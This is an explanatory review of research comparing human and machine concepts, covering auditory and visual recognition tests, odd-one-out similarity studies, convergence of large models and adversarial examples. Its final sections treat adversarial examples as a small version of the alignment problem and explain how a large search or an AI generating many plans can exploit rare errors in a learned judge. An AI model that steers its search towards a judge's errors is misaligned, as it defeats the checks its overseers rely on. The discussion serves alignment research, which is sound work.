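*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports that people far outperformed seven models on what it calls an auditory Turing test. The test's 131 recordings included two people talking at once, speech in heavy noise, stretched or reversed words, and audio CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The best model, an audio version of GPT-4o, solved 9 of the 131 (6.9 percent), and Whisper Base solved 6.

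Nine volunteers tried 23 audio challenges and solved 52 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 64 percent), with individual scores from 30 to 83 percent. Noever and McKee elsewhere describe human performance as "near-perfect", which is inconsistent with these figures. The total of 917 challenges they mention is the number of attempts by all seven models together.

The small number of listeners alone cannot explain a gap this wide. But people and models did not face the same full set of recordings, so the ratio of 52 to 6.9 percent does not measure how much better people hear. The Whisper models that the paper names and scores separately were the base, small and tiny versions, all weaker than the large one that beat people in noise. CAPTCHAs are also an unusual sample, because their designers choose sounds that defeat machines.

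Noever and McKee report that when voices overlapped, the recogniser often followed the louder one or switched between speakers, whereas people could keep following one speaker. Accuracy improved significantly when they first separated the voices with another program. The recogniser could evidently recognise at least some of the words but could not keep them apart from the other speaker's.

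## Do machines group things as people do?

A network can fail on different pictures than people do and still treat cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries. Most networks' groupings of objects match people's well above chance, and the match is closer for networks trained on captions or very large picture collections than for those trained on ImageNet alone. After extra training on human judgements, some networks match the majority judgement more often than individual people do. Researchers still dispute whether large models also come to resemble one another.

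### Which of three things does not belong?

The usual test is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives "cat, dog, candelabra" as an obvious case and "knife, table, candelabra" as an ambiguous one. Unlike ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, the task doesn't require people to agree on what a 5 means.

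Most studies use THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People see three objects and pick the odd one out. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios, and people have made about 4.7 million judgements. The similarity of two objects is the share of trios containing both in which people keep them together. Because people disagree about many trios, even a model that always predicted the most common answer would match only about 67 percent of individual answers. Guessing matches 33 percent, so the scores of models that do better than guessing should lie between these two figures.

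A network doesn't have to answer a question to take the test. Researchers show it the three pictures, record the vector that one of its last layers produces for each, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair:

s(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The two closest pictures stay together, and the third is the odd one out. Vectors of just two numbers are enough for an example. Suppose the first number measures how green and leafy a picture looks and the second how animal-like the object is. A lizard might have the vector (3, 2), a fern (3, 0) and a dog (0, 3). Then

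s(lizard, fern) = 9 / (3.61 × 3) ≈ 0.83

s(lizard, dog) = 6 / (3.61 × 3) ≈ 0.55

s(fern, dog) = 0

and the dog is the odd one out, though most people would presumably pick the fern. If the second number counted double, the vectors would be (3, 4), (3, 0) and (0, 6). The lizard's similarity would then be 0.60 to the fern and 0.80 to the dog, which makes the fern the odd one out. The network would have gained no information about lizards, only a different weighting of what it had.

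### From choices to dimensions

Millions of choices also make it possible to work out which properties people go by. A program gives every object a list of weights, none of them negative, and models the choices as

similarity(a, b) = w_a1 × w_b1 + w_a2 × w_b2 + …

p(a and b stay together) = exp(similarity(a, b)) / sum of exp(similarity) over the three pairs

The program starts with random weights for each object and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while pushing most weights towards zero. Each position in an object's list of weights is a dimension. Researchers don't specify what the dimensions mean, but the objects with the highest weights on a dimension usually belong to a group that is easy to name, such as animals, food, red things or tubes. With 66 dimensions, such a model predicts 64 percent of people's choices in trios it was not trained on, close to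 the ceiling of 67 percent.

The same procedure works on a network's choices, so researchers can compare the dimensions as well as the answers.

### Larger networks did not agree more with people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues ran the test on a wide range of image networks. A network's agreement with people was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of 0.099) or its number of weights. Networks with the same training goal agreed with people about equally well even when their designs differed, but networks with the same ResNet-50 design gave quite different results when their training goals differed. Two networks that learned to match altered copies of a picture and to separate them from other pictures agreed with people more than three that mainly learned to match copies, although those three did better on ImageNet.

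Training data mattered too. On trios where people's answers should be nearly unanimous, networks trained on captions or on a Google collection of some 3 billion pictures made almost no errors, while networks trained on ImageNet made many. Because these trios have a clear human answer, the low error rates are good evidence that the first two groups of networks agree with people.

The team then learned a linear transformation for each network to make its choices fit people's. The transformation reweights and mixes the network's numbers, like the doubling in the lizard example. On objects left out of the fitting, the networks trained on captions or the Google collection reached 60 to 61.5 percent agreement with people. The transformation also improved agreement in two other experiments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Much of the human grouping must therefore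 be recoverable from the networks' numbers, even where the raw distances do not show it. It was easier to recover for food and animals than for sports equipment or royal objects.

More data alone seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. The caption-trained networks learned from as few as 400 million pictures and as many as 6.6 billion, yet they scored nearly the same after the transformation.

### The same choice for a different reason

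In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the dimensions behind people's choices with those behind the choices of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They simulated 20 million choices by the network on 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, and the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55.

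Raters who did not know which dimensions came from people classed most of the human dimensions as being about meaning, such as being food or being a tool. They classed many more of VGG-16's dimensions as visual, such as being round or green, or as a mix of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP. Even dimensions that looked alike differed in the objects they covered. For example, VGG-16's animal dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and wire mesh.

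Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable share of trios, people and the network picked the same object for different reasons. Both might keep a lettuce and a cucumber together, one because they are vegetables and the other because they are green. Grouping objects the same way is therefore weak evidence that people and the network use the same features.

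The comparison may exaggerate the difference in how people and networks recognise things. Asking people which object is least similar invites them to think about what the objects are for, and VGG-16 was not asked this question. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, may rely mainly on visual properties when they first recognise an object.

Language models show the opposite tendency. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave about 4.7 million trios of objects each to ChatGPT-3.5, as written descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, as pictures. Of 66 dimensions in each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. That threshold is lenient, since two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance. But the models' dimensions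 also sorted objects into 18 everyday categories almost as well as the human dimensions did, with 83 percent correct for ChatGPT's, 78 percent for Gemini's and 87 percent for the human ones.

Neither model had the dimensions for particular colours, such as red or black, that people had. Both also sorted objects into finer categories than people did. ChatGPT, for example, separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports a related weakness in GPT-4o. When objects had the same shape and differed only in material, its choices matched people's in 47 percent of trios, where chance is 33 percent. The size of the shortfall is hard to judge without a figure for how often people agreed with one another.

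A model's answers can also match people's similarity judgments more closely than its image encoder does. For Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, Du and colleagues found that similarities computed from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those computed from distances in its image encoder correlated at 0.42. The decoder was trained on a lot of text about lettuces and cucumbers, and it can use that knowledge once it has identified the objects. A good score in this task may therefore reveal more about what a model has learned from language than about how it processes images.

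Their training goal partly explains why ordinary classifiers' groupings are less like people's. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it penalises calling a lizard a fern no more than calling it a snake. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares networks with the same design and training pictures. Those trained to predict a language model's vectors, which place related things close together, matched people's similarity judgements better than those trained on category labels.

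### Training networks on human judgements

If grouping depends on the training goal, researchers can make human grouping the goal. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with a method called AligNet:

1. They fitted a transformation to a large caption-trained network, the "teacher", so that it reproduced people's choices on THINGS. It reached 61.7 percent.
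2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's pictures into clusters, then drew trios with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible answer, which kept information about how doubtful a trio was.
4. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities without moving far from their original weights.

They also collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of trio. The table gives the 2024 preprint's figures for one student, an ImageNet classifier called ViT-B. As a control, the researchers also trained ViT-B to copy the same teacher without the adjustment to human choices. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

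| Kind of trio | ViT-B at first | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Copying the adjusted teacher | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Things of one category | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

ViT-B was already good at finding the boundaries between categories, which is what a classifier learns, but it did little better than guessing on trios of broadly different things. It gained 32 points on those trios, about 20 from copying a better "teacher" network and the other 12 from adjusting that teacher with human judgements. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, improved only with the adjusted teacher. Its score on such trios fell from 57.4 to 49.4 percent when it copied the unadjusted teacher and rose to 68.6 percent when it copied the adjusted one.

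A model that has learned typical answers can match the majority's answer more often than an individual can, because individual answers vary more. A score above the human figure therefore does not mean that ViT-B understands similarity better than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better image networks did before the extra training, and clearly worse than they did after it.

Before training, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. This rearrangement also improved recognition. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a class than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a network had failed on them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.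 Relations between concepts thus seem to affect which cases a network gets right, though part of the students' gain may come from the teacher's wider training rather than from the human judgements.

### Are large models converging?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models arrange things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world. If that is right, greater capability alone should remove many differences between models, and perhaps some between models and people.

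The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers give two models the same n items, for example pictures to one and their captions to the other. For each item i, they list the k items closest to it in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and compute

overlap = average over i of (number of items in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

If two lists of an item's ten nearest neighbours share three entries, the overlap for that item is 0.3. With 1,000 items, unrelated models would have an average overlap of about 0.01. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items, including how similar a cat is to a lorry or a teapot.

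Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that raw similarity scores can rise with model size even if nothing converges. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the best score from the larger set will tend to be higher by chance. The team corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure what scores chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in CKA and similar whole-table measures then largely disappeared, while the rise in neighbour overlap remained. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

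That correction is now also in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the upward trend in CKA, so they consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question. They also point out that neighbour overlap is a much weaker criterion than the hypothesis requires.

Models can be highly similar without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. The similarity before training must come from the models' shared design. Even if training did make models converge, the cause would be unclear, since models also share much of their training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality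 from similar models, because their similarity may partly reflect shared spurious correlations.

There is some evidence that the features image models share are more human-like than the ones they don't, though models could also converge on an arrangement that differs from the human one. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* split 162 image networks into dimensions and ranked each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in other networks. On average, the more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42 percent of people's odd-one-out choices and the other half predicted 37 percent, both far below the ceiling of 67 percent. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that networks with different training goals arranged objects quite differently at first and became much more alike after training on human judgements. At least at the sizes they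 tested, the networks had not reached a common arrangement on their own.

### Why good grouping does not prevent errors

Odd-one-out tests mostly use clear photographs of typical objects, and the human judgements on THINGS use one picture per object. If f(x) is the vector for a picture x, the test depends only on the distances between vectors such as f(cat), f(dog) and f(candelabra). An adversarial change d to the cat picture gives a new vector, f(cat + d), which may lie among the vectors for boats. The distances between the original vectors stay the same, so the network's score does not change. The score would also stay the same if the network misplaced a cat in an odd pose or a cat made of coloured dots.

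The test also does not penalize a network for confusing similar things. A network that mistook every cat for a dog would still group the two together and leave out the candelabra. Its groupings would look human, but its concept of a dog would wrongly include cats.

It is less obvious for speech than for images which groupings a machine should share with people. "Stop" sounds like "shop" but means nearly the same as "halt", and a speech recogniser must distinguish "stop" from "shop" whether or not it groups "stop" with "halt". Results on pictures of objects cannot show how speech recognisers group words.

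Even similarities computed from brain activity can fail to reflect differences of this kind. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues cite an experiment that compared people's odd-one-out choices with similarities computed from networks and from activity in the brain's visual areas. Both sets of similarities could be used to identify an object of a different category, but neither distinguished natural pictures from synthetic scrambled versions.

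## When does a failure show that a learned concept differs from ours?

A recognition failure is good evidence that a machine's concept differs from ours only when the error comes from the concept rather than the test conditions. Even then the difference may be very small, since two concepts differ if even one case falls under only one of them. How much the difference matters depends on how people use the system. A rare error may never appear in ordinary use, but a search for the input that the system rates highest can readily find it. That possibility is central to a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

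### From an error to a concept

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions a network that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road "snowplow". The inference from this error to the network's concept needs three premises:

1. People agree that the picture shows a school bus, and the network does not call it one.
2. The network's answers show which pictures its concept of a school bus covers.
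3. Concepts that cover different cases are different concepts.

People often leave out the premise that the network's answers match its learned concept, but the argument fails without it. Let H be the set of pictures that people call a school bus, A the set that the network classifies as one, and M the set that its learned concept covers. The overturned bus is in H but not in A, so H and A differ. Concluding that H and M differ also requires the premise that A and M are the same set.

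### What do people agree on?

Everyone agrees on what the school bus picture shows, but it is less clear that people agree in other well-known cases. A cat with elephant skin had no correct name, and in some of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, people could no longer see the original object either.

People may also agree about what they see and still give different answers. Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". Each might have given the other's answer second, so their different first choices do not show that they see the statue differently. Similarly, when a picture combines a teapot and a golf ball, people say "teapot" while many networks say "golf ball". If people had to rank several labels, as networks do, they would probably put "golf ball" high on the list.

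The philosopher Buckner (2020) describes a related distinction between what something resembles and what it appears to be. A cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one. Classifiers cannot express this distinction. When a network labels a pattern of black and white bars "crossword puzzle", it may only have picked the closest label available, as people did when Zhou and Firestone gave them the same labels.

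### Performance and competence

Firestone's main objection is that a system's answers may not show what it knows. He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what it does when using that knowledge. English speakers who know the grammar sometimes still say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses, because their attention or memory fails.

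Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish a lack of competence from a failure to show it. When infants watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They therefore expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Researchers suspected that chimpanzees fail to learn English because their vocal tracts cannot produce its sounds, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence.

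Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines equally fair:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Some adversarial changes are too small to alter even one brightness step on an ordinary screen, so people looking at that screen never receive them. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with such differences by making their networks view pictures through a model of the eye.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** They can have a fixed list of labels, or see each picture only briefly.
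- **Fit the task to each.** In one study, people recognised objects in small crops of a photograph until the crops reached a critical size, when accuracy collapsed. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, but the researchers had selected the crops using people's responses. When another team selected crops using a network's responses, the network's accuracy collapsed too.

These corrections show less than they first appear to. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that influenced people, but far less than they influenced networks. In the cropping experiments, people and networks needed different crops, which suggests that they relied on different features. Firestone acknowledges this difference but considers it less important than the fact that accuracy dropped sharply for both.

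He also cites networks that learned to classify by shape once researchers trained them on pictures with misleading textures. He argues that the earlier networks were capable of using shape, but their training had never required it. The retraining is evidence of what a network design can learn, not of what the original network had learned. The same distinction applies to his own example of missing knowledge, an English speaker who has never studied Mandarin. That person could learn the language but does not understand it now.

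A better test of competence leaves the learned concept as it is and changes only how the system has to use it. Linear probes do this, and so does switching off the parts of CLIP that respond to written words. In both cases, the system contained the relevant information even though it gave wrong answers. Without such a test, anyone could blame any failure on an unknown limit on performance.

Some differences between people and networks remain even when the comparison is fair. In an experiment that Firestone describes, researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than guessing on whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.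 Even ducklings can manage similar tasks. The researchers ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. The networks were from 2018, but Gemini 3 Pro still did far worse than adults at finding identical figures in BabyVision, though those puzzles also require a finer comparison of shapes.

The human side of a comparison needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the bias of measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Firestone suggests that a small child would almost certainly score low on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, even though the child has a human brain.

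### How large is the difference?

It is more useful to ask how much a learned concept differs from ours than whether it differs at all. Strictly, two concepts are different if they cover different cases, but by that standard two people who disagree about whether a toy gun is a gun have different concepts of a gun. The size of the difference, like an average error rate, depends on how much weight each input gets. On the photographs people usually take, a good classifier's concept of a cat may differ from ours by a percent or two. The difference is much larger if we give a large weight to noise pictures that the classifier classifies as cats with high confidence.

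Agreement on every case so far doesn't prove that two concepts are the same, either. Buckner cites Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Until that time, people who sort emeralds by "grue" and people who sort them by "green" accept exactly the same stones. When they later disagree, they discover a difference that was there from the start. Similarly, a pasture detector that has been shown cows only on grass will seem to recognize cows until it is shown one on a beach.

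### Noise, real patterns and artefacts

What an error shows about a concept also depends on what the system was responding to. Researchers have mostly debated whether networks shown adversarial examples respond to noise or to real properties of pictures that people overlook. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some of what they respond to are artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn does not change. The drop is not random, and someone who understands it can use it to work out the train's speed.

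Another of his examples comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and +1, the approximation is

f(t) ≈ (4/π) × (sin t + sin 3t / 3 + sin 5t / 5 + …)

Next to each jump, the sum of waves overshoots, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks the position of the jump but gives a false value there. Buckner points out that the overshoot in a heartbeat recording could help a doctor measure the rhythm, but would mislead one who needed the exact voltage to adjust a pacemaker.

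Some patterns are real even though people cannot see them. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Buckner suggests that networks may also detect real patterns that people cannot, such as those in how proteins fold.

If an adversarial change uses a real pattern, the network's concept of a cat depends partly on a feature that people do not use, even if that concept applies to the same ordinary photographs as ours. If the change exploits an artefact, the error is more like an optical illusion. People who understand length can still see two equal lines as unequal, so we can learn little from the illusion about their concept of length.

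Buckner recommends telling the two apart by triangulation, which means applying several different methods to the same data. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one. The evidence is mixed by this test, because adversarial examples transfer well between network designs but poorly between ways of training. Buckner cautions that nobody yet knows which design choices produce which patterns, so it is hard to decide how the compared networks should differ.

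### Does a good match show a similar concept?

Firestone warns against reading too much into machines' failures, and *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern about their successes. Researchers often call neural networks the best models of human vision because they classify pictures more accurately than other models and best predict people's errors and brain activity. The paper replies that these benchmarks do not show which features produce the match with people.

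Suppose an area of the brain responds only to shape and a network responds only to texture. If shape and texture correlate at 0.9 across a set of photographs, the network can predict 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variation in the brain area's response. On pictures in which shape and texture vary independently, it would predict none. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments that test specific hypotheses, as psychologists do with people.

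In one of the replies published with their article, Wichmann (2023) and two co-authors argued that the article does not show that such tasks are beyond neural networks in principle. They pointed out that older networks handled distorted pictures badly and relied more on texture than on shape, while some newer ones match people on many distortions and rely on shape about as much as people do. They claimed less about errors, saying only that newer networks make somewhat more human-like ones.

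In contrast, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) agrees with Bowers and colleagues that networks often reach human accuracy by different strategies, and reports that this problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. Both replies can be right, because a network can get better at recognizing distorted pictures while relying on features that people ignore. The tests on LAION-C's artificial distortions may be an example, since the best models matched or beat people but tended to fail on different pictures.

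Other replies defended neural networks as a general tool. One was *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). On this view, a failed test counts against one combination of design, data and training goal, and another network may still pass. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that networks can serve as a common framework for both the broad structure of human cognition and individual psychological findings. These are good reasons to keep using neural networks in psychology, but they don't show what a particular network has learned when it mistakes a bus for a snowplow.

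In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues replied to their critics. They accepted that neural networks will play an important part in modelling human vision, but still disagreed about what models are for and how to measure a model's resemblance to people. They also complained that hype had encouraged unjustified claims.

### A small version of the alignment problem?

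People recognise cats without being able to write down the rule they follow, so developers teach it to a machine with labelled examples. The machine then agrees with people about nearly all ordinary pictures, but a deliberate search can find pictures very close to these that it labels differently from people. Some researchers regard these adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem, because nobody can write down human values completely either, and developers again have to rely on examples and feedback.

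Salvatore and colleagues call these failures a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. They warn that good behaviour across all possible images and texts may be even harder to achieve than robust vision, which has eluded researchers for more than a decade. They also think it likely that, for any given word, vast numbers of meaningless texts would lead a language model to predict that word next. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 pieces, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

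The comparison understates the difficulty of alignment in one respect. If someone changes a picture of a cat very slightly, the correct label is still "cat", so developers can produce as many labelled training examples as they like. They have no similar rule for judging an unfamiliar plan. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay about adversarial examples and alignment, makes this objection and adds that developers would have to specify in advance what an attacker may change.

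Another commenter is less concerned, because an image classifier does raw perception with no process for correcting its own errors. A system that can reflect on its answer might notice that something is wrong. Reflection is not yet a dependable protection, since several leading models of 2026 still described elephants when shown an altered picture of a pizza.

### Reasons to expect similar concepts

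A more hopeful argument starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction in this sense is a summary that discards most details of a thing but keeps what is needed to predict its effects elsewhere. An astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a mass when calculating a planet's orbit, because the star's other details hardly affect it. If X is the full description of a thing, Y something far away and f(X) the summary, then

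p(Y | X) ≈ p(Y | f(X))

The hypothesis makes three claims:

- Most things in the physical world have such summaries, far shorter than their full descriptions.
- The summaries are largely the concepts that people already use, such as "tree" or "star".
- Many kinds of learning system, including neural networks, arrive at roughly the same summaries.

If all of this is true, a capable system should acquire something close to our concept of a tree by learning to predict the world. Early networks' preference for texture seems to count against the hypothesis, but those networks had only learned to sort still photographs into 1,000 classes, which requires much less than predicting what a thing will do. Researchers dispute the evidence on whether large models converge. The hypothesis also allows for concepts that people lack. Entropy was a useful concept long before anyone thought of it, so a more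 capable system may well find useful concepts that we haven't. Human values are a harder case than trees, because people and cultures disagree about them far more.

In 2022 Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, offered a more concrete reason for optimism. People had worried that an AI might learn almost everything about human values but leave out one essential part, with terrible results. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts her observation that image generators produce photorealistic faces without difficulty. A programmer describing a face by hand might forget the nostrils, but a trained generator doesn't. Language models likewise follow English rules for adjective order, although no one programmed them to. Learning from examples therefore seems to capture complicated concepts better than explicit rules do.

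The discussion *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* includes opposite conclusions from the finding that monkeys' visual neurons are about as easy to disturb as the units of adversarially trained networks. The optimistic one is that the parts of the brain that handle abstract ideas resemble those that handle vision, so a machine's concept of "good" could be at least as robust as a person's. The pessimistic one starts from a picture of a dog that researchers altered until a monkey's neurons responded as if to a pressure gauge, and more strongly than to any real picture of one. If a powerful system arranged the world to excite someone's sense of virtue in the same way, the result might seem virtuous only to that person.

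Both arguments rely on a large extrapolation from visual neurons to ethics. The monkeys also saw each picture for only about 100 milliseconds, and another commenter expected that they would identify the dog with more time.

### Random inputs and searches

The two sides could agree about how accurate learned concepts are on typical inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* locates the danger elsewhere, in using a learned concept to steer a very large search. Suppose a learned judge rates plans as good or bad and is wrong about one plan in a million. Suppose also that each of its errors is a bad plan with a higher score than any good plan. If someone picks a plan at random, the chance of getting one of these errors is 0.0001 percent. If a program examines N random plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is

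1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Plans examined | Chance that the top-rated plan is an error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a larger search is more likely to include a plan that the judge scores wrongly, and the program always keeps that plan. A program that can calculate how the score changes with each detail of a plan can find such an error by examining fewer plans. Attacks on image classifiers find errors this way.

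*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a real network with errors too rare for random tests to find. Researchers trained it on a million points to tell apart two spheres in many dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It then made no errors on 10 million random points, which suggests an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. Yet errors existed. The network had learned a stretched boundary, an ellipsoid, and classified a point as belonging to the inner sphere if

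x₁² / a₁² + x₂² / a₂² + … + xₙ² / aₙ² < 1

where the a's are the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Each should lie between 1 and 1.3, but most did not. A random point spreads its distance from the centre over all the directions, so axes that are too short and axes that are too long cancel out. A point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along an axis of length 0.9 gives 1 / 0.81, or about 1.23, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere. Random sampling would almost never produce such a point, but a search finds it easily.

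### When the search matters

A search is dangerous only if it can reach inputs that the network scores too highly. If a network's concept of a cat leaves out some unusual cats, those cats get low scores, and a search for the most cat-like picture will pass over them. The size of the errors also matters, because if no score is wrong by more than ε, the top-rated option is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, however large the search. A figure such as "one error in a million" gives the frequency of errors but not their size.

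When a system sorts someone's holiday photographs or transcribes dictation, its inputs do not depend on its scores, so its average error rate on such material is the relevant measure. This is also roughly true when a learned judge ranks 100 proposals that people wrote without trying to raise their scores. The danger arises when an attacker adjusts a picture until a classifier misclassifies it, or when an AI system generates huge numbers of plans and carries out the one that a learned judge scores highest.

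A second judge helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. In Nakkiran's experiment, about half of the standard adversarial examples also fooled a newly trained network. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same plan in only one in a trillion cases. A search can also target inputs that fool both judges.

This distinction also limits what we can conclude from Grace's point about faces. Generating a typical face is different from searching for the picture that a face detector would rate highest. Salvatore and colleagues' searches were closer to the latter, and they produced noise with standard classifiers but some recognisable animals with a very robust one, so the outcome depends on how developers train the classifier.

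*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces a 2018 exchange about whether training can remove enough of the errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expected that a powerful intelligence could always find such errors in networks trained by the usual methods, and that no realistic amount of computing power would eliminate them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with large enough networks and enough data.

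*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans cautiously towards Christiano's view because the image changes that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo calculated from adversarially trained networks also affected people. The largest changes measured 30 on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130, and random changes of that size did not affect people. These networks and people therefore seem to share some weak points.

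The results on CIFAR-10 partly support both sides. Robust accuracy has risen with more data and computing power, as Christiano expected, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the altered pictures. The test also covers only small changes to pictures from ten classes. A program that searches for the plan a judge rates highest may not be limited to plans close to those people have checked.
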